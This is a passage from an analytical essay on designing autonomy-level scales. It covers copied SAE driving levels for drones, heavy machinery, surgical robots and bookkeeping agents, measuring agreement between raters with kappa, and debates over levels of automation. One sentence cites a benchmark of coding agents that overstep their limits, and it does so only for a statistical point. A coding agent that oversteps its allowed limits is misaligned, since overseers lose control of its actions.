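No one in these experiments had to write a taxonomy. A student sketching coffee cups has a short time to produce several ideas, while a standards committee spends years on one text and receives comments from outsiders. Committees may also copy a familiar scheme on purpose, to keep their levels comparable with it. The University of Cambridge's *Thinking inside the box* notes that researchers know little about fixation in professional projects with conflicting objectives, long timescales and experienced teams, which fairly describes most standards work.

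The experiments therefore make premise 1 plausible, but they provide much less evidence about premise 4, because nobody reviewed the students' designs and sent them back for correction. For a more direct test, researchers could have two groups write levels for the same field and show the SAE levels to only one group. Without such a test, the best evidence comes from fields where people have already written scales from different starting points.

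### Drones graded from two starting points

Drones are one such field. TRL reproduces Clough's 2002 scale for military drones and a 2020 scale from the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots.

Clough built his levels on the "observe, orient, decide, act" loop, which Boyd developed to describe combat. A pilot observes the surroundings, works out what they mean, chooses a response and carries it out, then observes the result. Clough's guiding question was, "If you're replacing a human, why not measure like one?" His 11 levels describe what a drone can do at each step of the loop. At Level 1, the drone flies a mission that people planned in advance. At Level 4, it can change its own route after a fault or an unexpected event. From Level 5, it works as part of a group, sensing nearby aircraft and flying within 100 yards of them.

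The European Cockpit Association reworded the SAE levels for aircraft. It replaced the driving task with "management of flight" and the driver with the pilot-in-command, and added vertical movement to steering and speed.

| | Clough, 2002 | European Cockpit Association, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Observe, orient, decide, act | SAE levels |
| Levels | 0 to 10 | 0 to 5 |
| Cooperation between drones | Graded from Level 5 | Not graded |
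| Operating conditions | No separate entry | Limited up to Level 4, unlimited at Level 5 |
| Fallback | No separate entry | Pilot up to Level 3, then system or mission commander |

Suppose two fleets of ten drones are each mapping a forest after a fire. In the first, an operator assigns each drone a strip of land. In the second, the drones divide up the forest themselves and cover for one that breaks down. Clough's levels distinguish the two fleets, but the Association's don't, because the Association started from a scale for cars that grades one feature of one vehicle at a time.

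The rewording also left a gap. A car has two controls to automate, steering and speed, so SAE could cover every case by defining Level 1 as one of them and Level 2 as both. A drone has three, but the Association defined Level 1 as control in one direction and Level 2 as control in all three, so a drone that holds its course and height while the pilot controls its speed fits neither level.

TRL considers the Association's scale identical to SAE's apart from necessary changes of language, but the fallback also differs. At Levels 4 and 5, the table of roles assigns the fallback to the system or a mission commander, but under the definitions, the commander is not expected to respond to a request to intervene. The definitions closely follow SAE's, while the commander is an addition for aviation. The Association apparently changed one part of the scale without updating the other to match.

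Clough's starting point also limited where his levels apply. Levels 7 to 9 concern the "battlespace", and at Level 8 a drone infers an enemy's tactics. These levels suit a military drone, but a drone that inspects bridges has no enemy. It also has no group to cooperate with, so it is unclear how it could rise above Level 4, however well it worked alone. NASA planners found Clough's levels too numerous and too finely divided for high-altitude science flights, and chose a simpler set.

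The comparison is limited as evidence because the two scales are 18 years apart and a pilots' association has its own reasons to write about the pilot's role. Those differences could explain why only Clough graded cooperation, but not the missing case of two controls, which is hard to explain except by copied wording.

### Diggers, loaders and trucks

*Autonomous Heavy-Duty Mobile Machinery* (Machado, Eriksson and colleagues, 2021) describes driving around a worksite and manipulation as the two core functions of heavy machinery. Manipulation means using a tool such as a bucket to move or reshape material. The industry had no common autonomy scale, so companies adapted their own from the SAE levels. Those scales grade driving but don't adequately cover manipulation, which is often the reason for buying the machine.

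Machado, Ahonen and Ghabcheloo proposed a correction in 2021, in *Towards a Standard Taxonomy for Levels of Automation in Heavy-Duty Mobile Machinery*. They built on the SAE levels with a grid of six levels for driving and six for manipulation. An excavator that digs a trench by itself but needs a person to drive it to the next one can then have a high level for manipulation and Level 0 for driving.

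TRL did not have this problem because it started from four generic stages. Swinging a bucket and turning a wheel are both actions, and someone has to observe, understand and decide before doing either. The omission in the SAE-based scales therefore came from their starting point, not from any difficulty specific to diggers.

The grid corrected one inherited assumption but still rates each machine separately. In *Towards industrial autonomy*, Berger and Malm (2025) call it a step in the right direction but object that it neglects machines working together. In a mine, a loader may fill several trucks, and all of them may drive themselves while a dispatcher still directs each one by radio. The grid would give every machine a high level for driving, although the mine couldn't run without the dispatcher.

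Berger and Malm add one dimension for a fleet carrying out one work process and another for several fleets pursuing the goal of the whole site. They acknowledge that both still need suitable criteria. Their scheme modifies the 2021 grid, which was itself a correction, and each correction depended on somebody noticing what was missing.

ISO's *Earth-moving machinery* (2025) avoids the grid. Its vocabulary is close to SAE's, but it replaces the driving task with a "dynamic operating task", such as digging a trench. Raising the boom and curling the bucket count as functions, just as steering and braking do. ISO assigns levels to use cases, so a dozer's pushing, ripping and travel can each have their own level. A designer can evidently stay close to the SAE levels and still remove an assumption that came from cars, as long as someone examines what the task is.

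### What SAE-derived schemes commonly inherit

According to Berger and Malm, the SAE levels influenced the scales of other industries, including mining, construction, shipping and metros. The influence on metros is doubtful, because the edition of the metro standard they cite came out in 2014, the same year as the first J3016. Two scales can look alike because they address similar problems. But five assumptions recur often enough in schemes derived from SAE's to be worth checking for.

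The first assumption is that there is one operator. Drivers work alone, but a digger may need an operator in the cab and a colleague on the ground who keeps people out of its way. TRL therefore defined "human" to include a whole team. ISO goes further by separating the operator, who performs some of the work or the fallback, from the "supervisor of autonomous system", who oversees the machines, controls them only indirectly and doesn't perform the fallback. Someone who watches 20 driverless trucks from an office is a supervisor, a role with no counterpart in a scale that includes only drivers and passengers.

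SAE-derived schemes also tend to treat work as one continuous task. Driving is continuous while the car is moving, so it makes sense for SAE to count only "sustained" automation. The European Cockpit Association kept that word in its scheme for drones, where it fits fairly well, but it is less suited to work that arrives in separate pieces, such as invoices or insurance claims. A system might complete one piece alone and pass the next to a person.

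The assumption that a person can serve as the fallback has drawn the sharpest criticism, even for cars. In *Unsafe At Any Level*, Canellas and Haga (2020) object to "leftover allocation", in which designers automate whatever the technology permits and leave the rest to a person. At Level 2, that person must watch the road and correct the system, but engineers have known since the 1950s that people can't monitor this way for long. They compare the driver to a member of a two-person team who never sees the instructions, may have to finish the job without notice, and gets all the blame if the job goes wrong.

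They hold the levels partly responsible for fatal crashes of Level 2 cars. That blame is somewhat overstated, because SAE's standard describes divisions of work and doesn't require anyone to build them. Their criticism applies more directly to someone copying the scale, because listing what the machine does at each level and leaving the rest to a person doesn't show that anyone can do the rest.

Inagaki (稲垣, 2018), in *何のための自動運転？* ("What is automated driving for?"), a set of lecture slides, examines the handover at Level 3. With ten seconds' warning at 120 kilometers per hour, a car travels 333 meters before the driver must be in control, and the driver may not have been watching the road. Working with Sheridan, Inagaki used the middle of Sheridan's generic scale to compare four ways for the car to hand over, from worst to best:

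1. The car asks the driver to take over and switches its system off at once.
2. It asks, and switches off after a fixed time.
3. It does the same, but the driver can refuse, in which case it brings itself to a safe state.
4. It switches off only after confirming that the driver has taken over, and otherwise brings itself to a safe state.

Inagaki reads the basic version of Level 3 as the second option. The fourth option ranks best, but it didn't match the definition of either Level 3 or Level 4 in the 2016 edition of J3016. The ranking comes from a mathematical model, not from tests with drivers. Still, a designer who copies Level 3 into a new field could also copy a weak form of handover, and comparing Level 3 with a generic scale is one way to notice this.

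The number of levels is also commonly inherited. SAE adapted its scale largely from a 2013 German scale with five levels, keeping most of its structure and adding a top level for driving without limits on conditions. SAE's six levels are therefore the result of one committee's decision about cars. The 2021 grid for heavy machinery also has six levels on both axes, although there is no reason specific to buckets for using six. In TRL, the number of levels varies from stage to stage.

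Finally, a numbered scale suggests that a higher level is better. Inagaki rejects this and thinks "modes" would have been a better word than "levels". Canellas and Haga report Sheridan saying that he never meant his own scale as "a prescription for designing automation". A ranking also draws attention to what a machine can do alone, when changing its surroundings may be cheaper and safer. London's Docklands Light Railway has run without drivers on board since 1987, largely because its trains stay on a closed track. TRL describes a European scale that grades roads instead of cars, from E, where a car has to recognize everything for itself, to A, where the road can guide vehicles on speed and lane. Improving a road's grade could help a car more than raising the car from Level 3 to Level 4.

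### An audit, feature by feature

A designer can look for contamination by listing every feature of a draft and recording three things about each:

1. Where the feature came from.
2. Which fact about the target domain supports it.
3. What people would lose without it.

A feature can stay if a fact supports it. Otherwise, it should be removed if little would be lost, or rewritten if a lot would be. The levels' numbers, names and order all count as features, since people rarely question them.

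Take an invented scale for bookkeeping agents, programs that record a company's transactions and pay its bills. The designer has transferred the SAE levels in a hurry:

- Level 0: The bookkeeper does everything.
- Level 1: The agent either records transactions or pays bills, but not both.
- Level 2: The agent does both while the bookkeeper watches for mistakes.
- Level 3: The agent also looks for mistakes, and the bookkeeper takes over when it asks.
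- Level 4: The agent resolves problems by itself, for certain kinds of company.
- Level 5: The agent does the same for every company.

The draft reads well, which is part of the danger. An audit might produce this:

| Feature | Source | Supporting fact in bookkeeping | Lost without it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bookkeeper | SAE's driver | None; many companies have one person enter bills and another approve payments, to prevent fraud | Short wording | Name each role |
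| One subtask at Level 1, both at Level 2 | Steering and speed | None; the two subtasks carry very different risks | A simple count | Grade recording and paying separately |
| Constant watching at Level 2 | SAE's Level 2 | None; entries can wait for review | A human check | Replace with approval or later review |
| Takeover on request | SAE's Level 3 | Staff can solve most problems, but need time to read the documents | Any plan for difficult cases | Keep, with a stated response time |
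| Limited conditions | Operational design domain (ODD) | Tax rules differ between countries | Buyers couldn't tell whether an agent suits them | Keep, at every level |
| Level for every company | SAE's Level 5 | None; no bookkeeper knows every country's rules | A distant goal | Remove |
| Six levels | SAE | None | Familiar numbers | Let the number follow from the work |

The second row matters most. Steering and speed are about equally dangerous to get wrong, so counting them is reasonable for a car. In bookkeeping, the company can usually correct a wrong entry the next day, but it may never recover money sent to a fraudster. Yet the draft puts an agent that only records transactions at the same level as one that only pays bills.

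After the audit, the designer might use three levels for recording and the same three for paying. At the lowest level, staff do the work. At the next, the agent prepares each item and staff approve it. At the highest, the agent completes the work and staff review it afterward. The vendor would separately state which countries and kinds of company the agent suits, and who handles the cases it can't.

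The middle level looks a lot like the middle of Sheridan's scale, where the computer acts if the person approves. This approval requirement is another inherited feature, so it belongs in the audit. It passes easily because many companies already require someone to approve a payment before it goes out.

The designer shouldn't fill in the table alone. Someone who does the bookkeeping should supply the facts, because a person who has just copied a feature can usually think of a plausible reason for it. The fixation experiments offer some support for making the check explicit. In *Overcoming Design Fixation Through Education and Creativity Methods*, Howard, Maier and colleagues (2013) gave Jansson and Smith's three problems to 12 teams of master's students. Teams that had learned about fixation copied fewer features than the control group (p = 0.025, meaning that if the teaching had no effect,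 a difference this large would arise by chance in about one in 40 such experiments). The University of Cambridge describes research in which designers at innovation consultancies guarded against fixation best by reflecting on earlier episodes of it. A written audit involves similar reflection, but neither study tested one, and 12 teams are a small sample.

An audit that starts from the draft's features can't find what the draft leaves out. The designer should therefore also list important facts about the work and check which feature deals with each. For bookkeeping, the list might include tax deadlines, clients who send their receipts late, and criminals who send convincing invoices with a new bank account number. The draft has no feature for this kind of fraud, because SAE's scale doesn't grade how well a car copes with people who try to deceive it. The designer could add a rule that a person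 confirms every change to a supplier's bank details, whatever the agent's level.

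## Testing whether a finished scheme is usable

Although the audited bookkeeping scale suits its field on paper, two accountants may still grade the same agent differently, and a client may misunderstand the grade. The designer can find such problems only by having people try the scale.

The ten characteristics that Eliot wants in a set of levels are scope, sufficiency of reason, completeness, applicability, usefulness, understandability, foolproofness, simplicity, differentiability and logical progression. His case that the legal levels have all ten rests on argument alone, since he doesn't report asking any lawyer to grade a product or explain a level in their own words. A designer can turn his characteristics into six tests:

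| Test | How to run it | Eliot's characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Grade varied real systems and count those that fit no level, or more than one | Scope, completeness |
| Distinct levels | Find neighboring levels that raters confuse, then reword or merge them | Differentiability, sufficiency of reason, simplicity |
| Agreement between raters | Have several people grade the same systems independently | Applicability |
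| Comprehension | Ask intended readers what they would have to do at each level | Understandability, logical progression |
| Resistance to inflated claims | Ask someone to argue for the highest level the wording allows | Foolproofness |
| Value for decisions | Compare decisions that people make with and without the levels | Usefulness |

The coverage test needs awkward cases, because ordinary ones rarely expose a gap. For example, a bookkeeping agent might pay bills under $100 by itself and ask for approval to pay larger ones. This agent fits two of the audited scale's levels for paying, so the designer has to decide whether to grade small and large payments separately.

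To test whether the levels progress logically, the designer can shuffle their descriptions and ask readers to put them in order. The IMO's four degrees for ships would probably fail this test, since a ship without a crew can have less automation than one with a crew.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who grade systems independently will sometimes agree by luck, especially if there are few levels. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

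kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. *Trace2Eval* (2026), a study of how to evaluate coding agents, explains that chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each level.

Suppose two accountants grade 100 bookkeeping agents and give 70 of them the same level, when chance alone would produce 30 matches. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.57, which means the accountants reached 57% of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

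Researchers often call agreement values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *Reliability of patient-reported complications following hip or knee arthroplasty procedures* gives the full set of labels. These labels are only conventions, and moderate agreement may be enough for a market survey but not for a rule that sends every top-level agent to an outside auditor.

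Kappa can be low even when raters usually agree. In this invented example, both accountants put 90 of 100 agents at Level 1:

| | Second accountant: Level 1 | Second accountant: Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First accountant: Level 1 | 83 | 7 |
| First accountant: Level 2 | 7 | 3 |

The accountants agree on 86 of the 100 agents. But chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.22. The low kappa is informative because it reflects their disagreement about Level 2. The table shows that each accountant put ten agents at that level, but they agree on only three of those.

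*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that overstep their limits, calls this the "prevalence paradox", after a 1990 paper by Feinstein and Cicchetti. Some of its AI judges agreed with human annotators on most cases but had kappas around or below zero for rare violations. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026), raters agreed on 10 of 11 items for each of two questions, but kappa was 0.851 for one and 0.761 for the other. On another question they gave every item the same score, which left kappa undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

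Testers should therefore report kappa along with the raw agreement and the number of systems at each level. They should also choose a sample with enough systems at every level, even if most products on the market are at a single level.

Ordinary kappa treats a disagreement between Levels 1 and 2 the same as one between Levels 1 and 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for close ratings, which makes sense for ordered levels but less so for the SAE levels if they are "nominal", as SAE International maintains. For three or more raters, researchers use Fleiss' kappa or a similar statistic, Krippendorff's alpha.

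*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used both weighted and Fleiss' kappa, and repeated five questions to see whether annotators agreed with themselves. Annotators gave the same answer 82% of the time on average, with a weighted kappa of 0.69. Anyone testing autonomy levels could likewise have raters grade a few systems twice, say, a week apart, because raters who can't reproduce their own grades are unlikely to reproduce each other's.

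How raters disagree can suggest a remedy. *Trace2Eval* compares each grader with a reference that people have agreed on and checks whether the grader tends to score too high or too low. A rater who is always one level too high has probably misread a definition, and a short explanation may help. If raters scatter in both directions around one boundary, the designer should check its wording. The lowest kappa in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* was 0.577, on a question where raters had trouble telling level 1 from level 2.

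### Raters who graded AI agents

Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, had three researchers grade ten applications built with AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for AI agents. The raters read the code without running it. They graded five attributes, each on three levels:

| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestration | Developer fixes how agents interact | Agents interact without limit | 0.67 |
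| Human in the loop | Agent always consults the user | Agent never consults the user | 0.65 |
| Environment | Limits on internet, memory and computing | Access to the internet and the local machine | 0.60 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0.47 |
| Actions | Conversation only | Agent can run any code | 0.30 |

The overall kappa was 0.64, which counts as substantial agreement. The raters had unusually concrete instructions, because they could look up each attribute in the code. For instance, AutoGen has a setting for human input with the values "always", "terminate" and "never".

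The raters couldn't judge an agent's possible actions from AutoGen's settings alone, because application developers can add their own tools. When rating observability, they also had trouble deciding whether logs written for developers make an ordinary user aware of what the agent is doing.

The low kappa for actions may exaggerate how much the raters disagreed. In the final grades, eight of the ten applications were at the highest level for actions and two were at the middle one. If the individual ratings had the same spread, agreement expected by chance was about 68% for actions and 38% for orchestration, so kappas of 0.30 and 0.67 correspond to raw agreement of about 78% and 80%. The same explanation doesn't apply to observability, because its final grades were evenly split between two levels.

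Cihon and colleagues also found a question that better wording might not answer. One agent could need approval after trying several ways to find information, while another could need it after every mouse click. Which agent is more autonomous may depend on how much the actions matter.

Ten applications are a small sample, and buyers or regulators might agree less than researchers who can read code. Reading code also can't reveal behavior that appears only when an agent runs. Still, the test provides better evidence of agreement than most autonomy schemes have.

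The AI Agent Index graded 30 agents with Feng and colleagues' levels and used another method to keep the grades consistent. Staufer and colleagues made each of seven annotators responsible for certain kinds of information across all the agents, then cross-checked the results. Because the same annotator interpreted a level for many products, the products are easier to compare. But this method doesn't test whether a different annotator would have interpreted the level the same way.

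Two other studies measured agreement on closely related judgments. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 52 AI experts rated tasks from jobs across the US workforce, with at least two experts rating each task. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.511 for how much human agency a task would feasibly involve and 0.539 for how far current AI could automate it, even though the researchers arranged further reviews to keep the ratings for each task close together.

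In *DelegationBench* (2026), three annotators read 156 scenarios and decided whether an AI agent should act, ask, request or refuse. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.437 on the four answers and 0.543 after the researchers merged these into acting and not acting. Merging levels in an autonomy scheme can also raise agreement, but it removes distinctions that somebody may need.

One annotator gave the highest possible confidence rating to 155 of the 156 answers, yet agreed with the other two annotators only 65% and 69% of the time, so a designer shouldn't assume that confident raters are reliable. The result also matters for Feng and colleagues' Level 4, where an agent seeks approval only for consequential actions, because people evidently disagree about when an agent should stop and check.

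High agreement between raters wouldn't prove that a scheme measures autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* notes that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Two raters who assigned levels from the same benchmark score would agree perfectly, but they would be grading capability instead of autonomy.

### Surgical robots on a transferred scale

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, tried to grade every surgical robot the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared from 2015 to 2023. They started from Yang and colleagues' levels for medical robots, then drew on later research, emerging standards and comments from surgeons. A search through 37,981 records turned up 49 robots:

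| Level | What the robot does | Robots | With clinical test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Helps while the surgeon controls every movement | 42 (86%) | 13 |
| 2 | Carries out a preprogrammed task that the surgeon selects | 4 (8%) | 3 |
| 3 | Proposes plans for the patient and carries out the one the surgeon approves | 3 (6%) | 3 |
| 4 | Chooses the best plan and carries it out once the surgeon approves | 0 | – |
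| 5 | Handles the whole operation without approval | 0 | – |

Level 0 is missing because it covers only equipment without a robot.

The levels cover every robot, but a hospital comparing two products will usually find both at Level 1. That level includes robots that filter out a surgeon's hand tremor and robots that limit where the surgeon can move an instrument. TRL's levels for construction machines have a separate grade for machines that restrict their operator, and surgeons might value the same distinction.

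One researcher screened the records and identified the robots. Lee and colleagues report no independent second grading, so nobody can calculate a kappa. A high kappa would have been hard to reach, because 86% of the robots were at Level 1, which puts chance agreement at about 0.75. Two raters who agreed on 90% of the robots would have a kappa of only about 0.6.

Published grades already conflict, even between sources that both use a six-level scale of surgical autonomy. Lee and colleagues put the TSolution One, which mills bone for hip and knee operations while a surgeon watches, at Level 3. *Surgery 4.0*, an article on the future of operating rooms, puts robotic bone milling at Level 4.

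Raters can easily disagree this way because at both of those levels the robot carries out a plan that the surgeon has approved. The levels differ in whether the robot offered the surgeon a choice of plans or picked the best one itself, which is hard to tell by watching it mill a bone. It might help to ask raters a direct question, such as "Does the surgeon choose among plans?", and to ask for evidence from the robot's manual.

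Researchers still use the scale widely. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* calls Yang and colleagues' six levels the field's "primary reference point" and describes Lee and colleagues' review as the most rigorous mapping of robots onto levels. Such wide use would satisfy Nickerson and colleagues' test of usefulness, but it hasn't resolved the conflict over bone milling.

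The evidence on decisions is mixed. Six of the seven robots at Levels 2 and 3 had clinical test data, compared with 13 of the 42 at Level 1. But the FDA treated all 49 as moderate-risk devices, so the levels made no difference to the formal risk class. The empty top levels may matter more in future, since some experts expect the FDA to put robots at those levels in its high-risk class, which has the strictest approval process.

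Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a level doesn't measure risk, because risk depends on the procedure. One of the three Level 3 robots in their review transplants hair, while every neurosurgery robot they reviewed is at Level 1. If a regulator based testing requirements on level alone, the hair transplant robot could face more testing than the neurosurgery robots.

### What drivers understand

*Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* (Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, 2018) tested the SAE levels on 292 drivers. The researchers gave 111 of them SAE's names and definitions. The other 181 got a plainer set of six categories, with one of three sets of names.

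For each category, participants ticked the tasks they would still perform: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the surroundings, responding in an emergency, or none of these. They earned a point for each of the five boxes they correctly ticked or left blank.

The average score was 2.77 out of 5. Someone who ticked boxes at random would average 2.5. Participants did best near the ends of the scale, and the plainer categories gave mixed results:

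| SAE level | Plainer name | Which group answered more accurately |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Intervention technology | SAE |
| 1: Driver assistance | Assisted driving | Plainer |
| 2: Partial driving automation | Supervised driving | No significant difference |
| 3: Conditional driving automation | Self-driving test vehicle | Plainer |
| 4: High driving automation | Conditional self-driving | SAE |
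| 5: Full driving automation | Driverless | No significant difference |

Even this comparison favors the plainer categories, because Seppelt and colleagues picked the best of three names for each category after seeing the scores, then compared it with SAE's single name. Matching a "self-driving test vehicle" to Level 3 is also questionable, because a professional must supervise the test vehicle, whereas the person in a Level 3 car may stop supervising. The two groups were answering about different cars, so the plainer category's higher score there is weak evidence about its wording.

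"Conditional self-driving" scored only 1.62, well below random ticking, so people misunderstood the term rather than merely being unsure. The correct answer was that they would perform none of the tasks. The definition mentioned limited conditions, such as highways only, and the question didn't specify that the system was switched on, so some participants may have been thinking about the rest of the trip, when they would have to drive. Any scale with an operational design domain (ODD) can cause this confusion unless it includes instructions for what to do outside the ODD.

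Participants also rated how well each name fitted its definition. "Self-driving test vehicle" was among the best-rated names, but answers about it averaged around 2.5, no better than random ticking. People can be satisfied with wording they have misunderstood, which is another reason to be cautious about TRL's workshop ratings.

Seppelt and colleagues suggest telling consumers only whether they are "driving" or "riding". This fits the finding that people understood the extremes best, but the surveys didn't test those two labels. The sample was also unusual, since respondents averaged about 62 years old and had volunteered through notices on MIT websites and elsewhere online.

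They also point out that the SAE levels divide up the work of driving but omit the work that automation adds for the driver, such as watching the system, responding to its messages and deciding whether conditions are suitable for it. A designer in another field should include this supervisory work in both the levels and the comprehension test. For example, the client of a bookkeeping agent needs to know who enters the invoices and who will notice when the agent stops entering them.

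### Resisting inflated claims

To test whether vendors could exaggerate a product's autonomy level, a scheme's designer can give the same product to a salesperson and an independent rater. The salesperson argues for the highest level the scheme's wording could support, and the rater assigns a level based on evidence. The larger the gap between the two levels, the more room the scheme leaves for inflated claims.

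Lee and colleagues found that the manufacturers of three surgical robots advertised AI or machine learning features that didn't appear in the FDA's summary documents, but they didn't investigate why. If a scheme's levels depend on techniques, as some of Eliot's examples do, a manufacturer could raise its robot's level just by advertising such features. Levels that depend on what the surgeon does are harder to exaggerate.

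Outside raters may also lack the evidence to challenge a claim. Staufer and colleagues invited developers to comment on their agents' entries in the AI Agent Index, but got substantive comments for only 4 of the 30. Raters in a similar position must rely mostly on what companies choose to publish.

Eliot mentions that a vendor who claims Level 4 could face legal liability if the product does not qualify, and that some vendors might avoid the levels for this reason. But a court would find it hard to hold a vendor to a level that raters assign by a "reasonableness test". Precise definitions would make the threat of liability more credible, though they might also make vendors more reluctant to state a level.

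### Do levels predict how well people perform?

Some designers want levels to record who does what and also to predict whether operators will work faster, become overloaded or miss a failure if a machine goes up a level. Researchers disagreed about this second use of levels in a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*.

David Kaber, an engineer who had helped develop such levels, wrote the opening article. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, he reviewed several criticisms, including that the levels don't identify who is responsible for the outcome and that designers should never use some levels. He also acknowledged that experiments had given inconsistent results.

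Kaber wanted to keep the levels and repair them. In slides from a later talk, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions* (2019), Kaber wrote that each level should come with a description of how people respond to it. For a Level 3 car, the description would cover the driver's performance, workload and awareness of the situation, in normal driving and when something goes wrong.

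Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, replied that finer detail wouldn't fix a faulty concept. They examined the 18 studies in the main statistical review of the subject, which Onnasch and colleagues published in 2014. Only four used participants who weren't students, and those four gave little support to predictions of performance based on levels. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that such predictions might hold for simple work, but object to extending them to complex work, such as running a nuclear plant.

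They also describe practitioners who gave up on levels. Several airlines first arranged cockpit automation in a rigid hierarchy in their policies. But pilots can use the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in many combinations, and these didn't form a single order. The airlines revised their policies to let pilots choose a suitable combination. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels of automation useful. Nobody said yes, and he reported that his technical group considered them not "fit for purpose" in designing drilling automation.

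These cases are stronger evidence of how useful levels are for making decisions than another laboratory study would be, because the users had a real job to do. But there are only two cases, and critics chose them. The airlines' problem also came partly from the rigid ordering, which a scheme that grades each feature separately would avoid.

Christopher Wickens, who helped develop the four-stage model that TRL adapted, defended the approach. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), he argued that simplifying and elaborating the model could meet some of Kaber's concerns. His version combines stages and levels into a "degree of automation". NASA slides give the example of a device that helps pilots avoid collisions. At a low degree, the device displays all nearby aircraft. At higher degrees, it displays only the most threatening one, suggests "climb or turn left", or orders the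 pilot to climb.

The theory predicts a "lumberjack effect", named after the saying that taller trees fall harder. As the degree of automation rises, people perform better and have less work while the automation functions, but they cope worse when it fails. For example, surgeons with a more automated navigation aid should work faster and more accurately than surgeons with a less automated one, but do worse when the aid makes a mistake. The 18 studies supported this pattern overall.

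Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the effect in a realistic nuclear plant simulator. Crews of licensed operators followed test procedures with different degrees of computer help. When a valve failed, a higher degree of automation didn't make their performance worse, and their measured awareness of the situation improved. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, raised five objections:

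1. The valve failed, but the computer help didn't, and the theory is about failures of the automation itself.
2. The measure of awareness covered which readings were important, not what the readings were at the time.
3. The operators' own ratings fitted the lumberjack effect, but Jamieson and Skraaning gave them little weight.
4. Eight crews may have been too few to detect a difference.
5. The experiment didn't measure performance in routine conditions, which the theory compares with performance after a failure.

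The first objection is the most damaging. Help with a procedure could plausibly make people better at dealing with a broken valve, but this doesn't show how they would manage if the help itself gave wrong instructions. But rejecting one experiment doesn't provide the missing evidence from complex work, and Wickens and colleagues concede that the question is still open.

According to Kaber, Mica Endsley, who studies how people keep track of what a system is doing, considered levels useful but wanted a broader model that also included interface design. Her slides, *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, describe an "automation conundrum" in which overseers become less able to notice a problem and take over as automation becomes more reliable and extensive. If she is right, a machine could become more dangerous to supervise as it improves, even if its level stays the same.

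Others in the special issue were less hopeful. Kaber reports that Missy Cummings saw no use for levels in design beyond classifying systems, while Matthew Johnson and colleagues proposed coactive design, which starts from how people and machines depend on each other. Sheridan expected the design of large systems to remain a matter "mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

The dispute matters to a scheme's author whenever a level leads to a rule about people. A mining company that records its trucks as driving themselves under supervision needs raters who agree on that level. If it also decides that one supervisor can watch 20 trucks at that level, it is predicting human performance and should test the prediction with supervisors, including when the automation fails.

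### The evidence for each starting point

The tests so far give uneven evidence for the four ways to start a scheme. A dash marks a test that none of the works discussed ran:

| Starting point | Agreement between raters | Comprehension | Value for decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic scale, unchanged | Alpha of 0.511 for human agency in tasks, in *Future of Work with AI Agents* | – | Mostly laboratory support for predicting performance, disputed for complex work |
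| Generic scale, adapted | – | Favorable workshop ratings of TRL's levels, but no test of understanding | Expected usefulness only |
| Fresh start | Kappas from 0.30 to 0.67 in Cihon and colleagues | – | The IMO's degrees helped organize a review of its rules, but the draft code dropped them |
| Transfer | Conflicting grades for bone-milling robots | Poor for the SAE levels themselves; transfers untested | More clinical data at higher levels in Lee and colleagues, but no effect on FDA risk class |

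Some schemes fit these categories only loosely. Cihon and colleagues took inspiration from the SAE and medical levels but built their attributes around AutoGen's settings, so their scheme is closest to a fresh start.

Nobody should rank the strategies by these figures, because the studies differ in field, raters and number of levels. None of them compares all four strategies in one field. An experiment that did so could go as follows:

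1. Choose a field without an established scheme, such as software that handles insurance claims, and write one briefing about the work.
2. Recruit 24 design teams and randomly assign six to each strategy, with equal time and access to claims staff. Teams that must leave a generic scale unchanged choose the scale and write instructions for raters.
3. Remove the names and history from the finished schemes. Have new raters grade the same 60 systems, with each rater using only one scheme.
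4. Ask claims staff and customers what they would have to do at each level, and ask salespeople to argue for the highest level they can.
5. Have managers decide how many staff should check the software's work, with and without the levels, and compare their decisions with those of experts who know the systems well.

The schemes would have different numbers of levels, and raters tend to agree more easily when there are fewer levels. The researchers should therefore also ask every rater the same practical question, such as whether a person must approve each payment, and have them answer it from the level alone. They should count each team's scheme as one result, because thousands of ratings of six schemes still come from only six attempts at a strategy.

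If schemes from the same starting point differed as much from each other as from the rest, the team's skill would matter more than the strategy. That would support Eliot's view that any of the four strategies can produce a good scheme. But if teams that transferred a scheme repeatedly assumed a single operator, while teams that started afresh described the several people who handle a claim, that would be direct evidence of contamination.

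## Choosing between one common scale and separate domain scales

The four ways to start a scheme assume that it will cover only one field. A transport ministry that oversees cars, drones and ships also has to decide whether to grade them all on one common scale or write a separate scale for each. A company that gives one AI agent several kinds of work faces the same choice.

### Arguments for each

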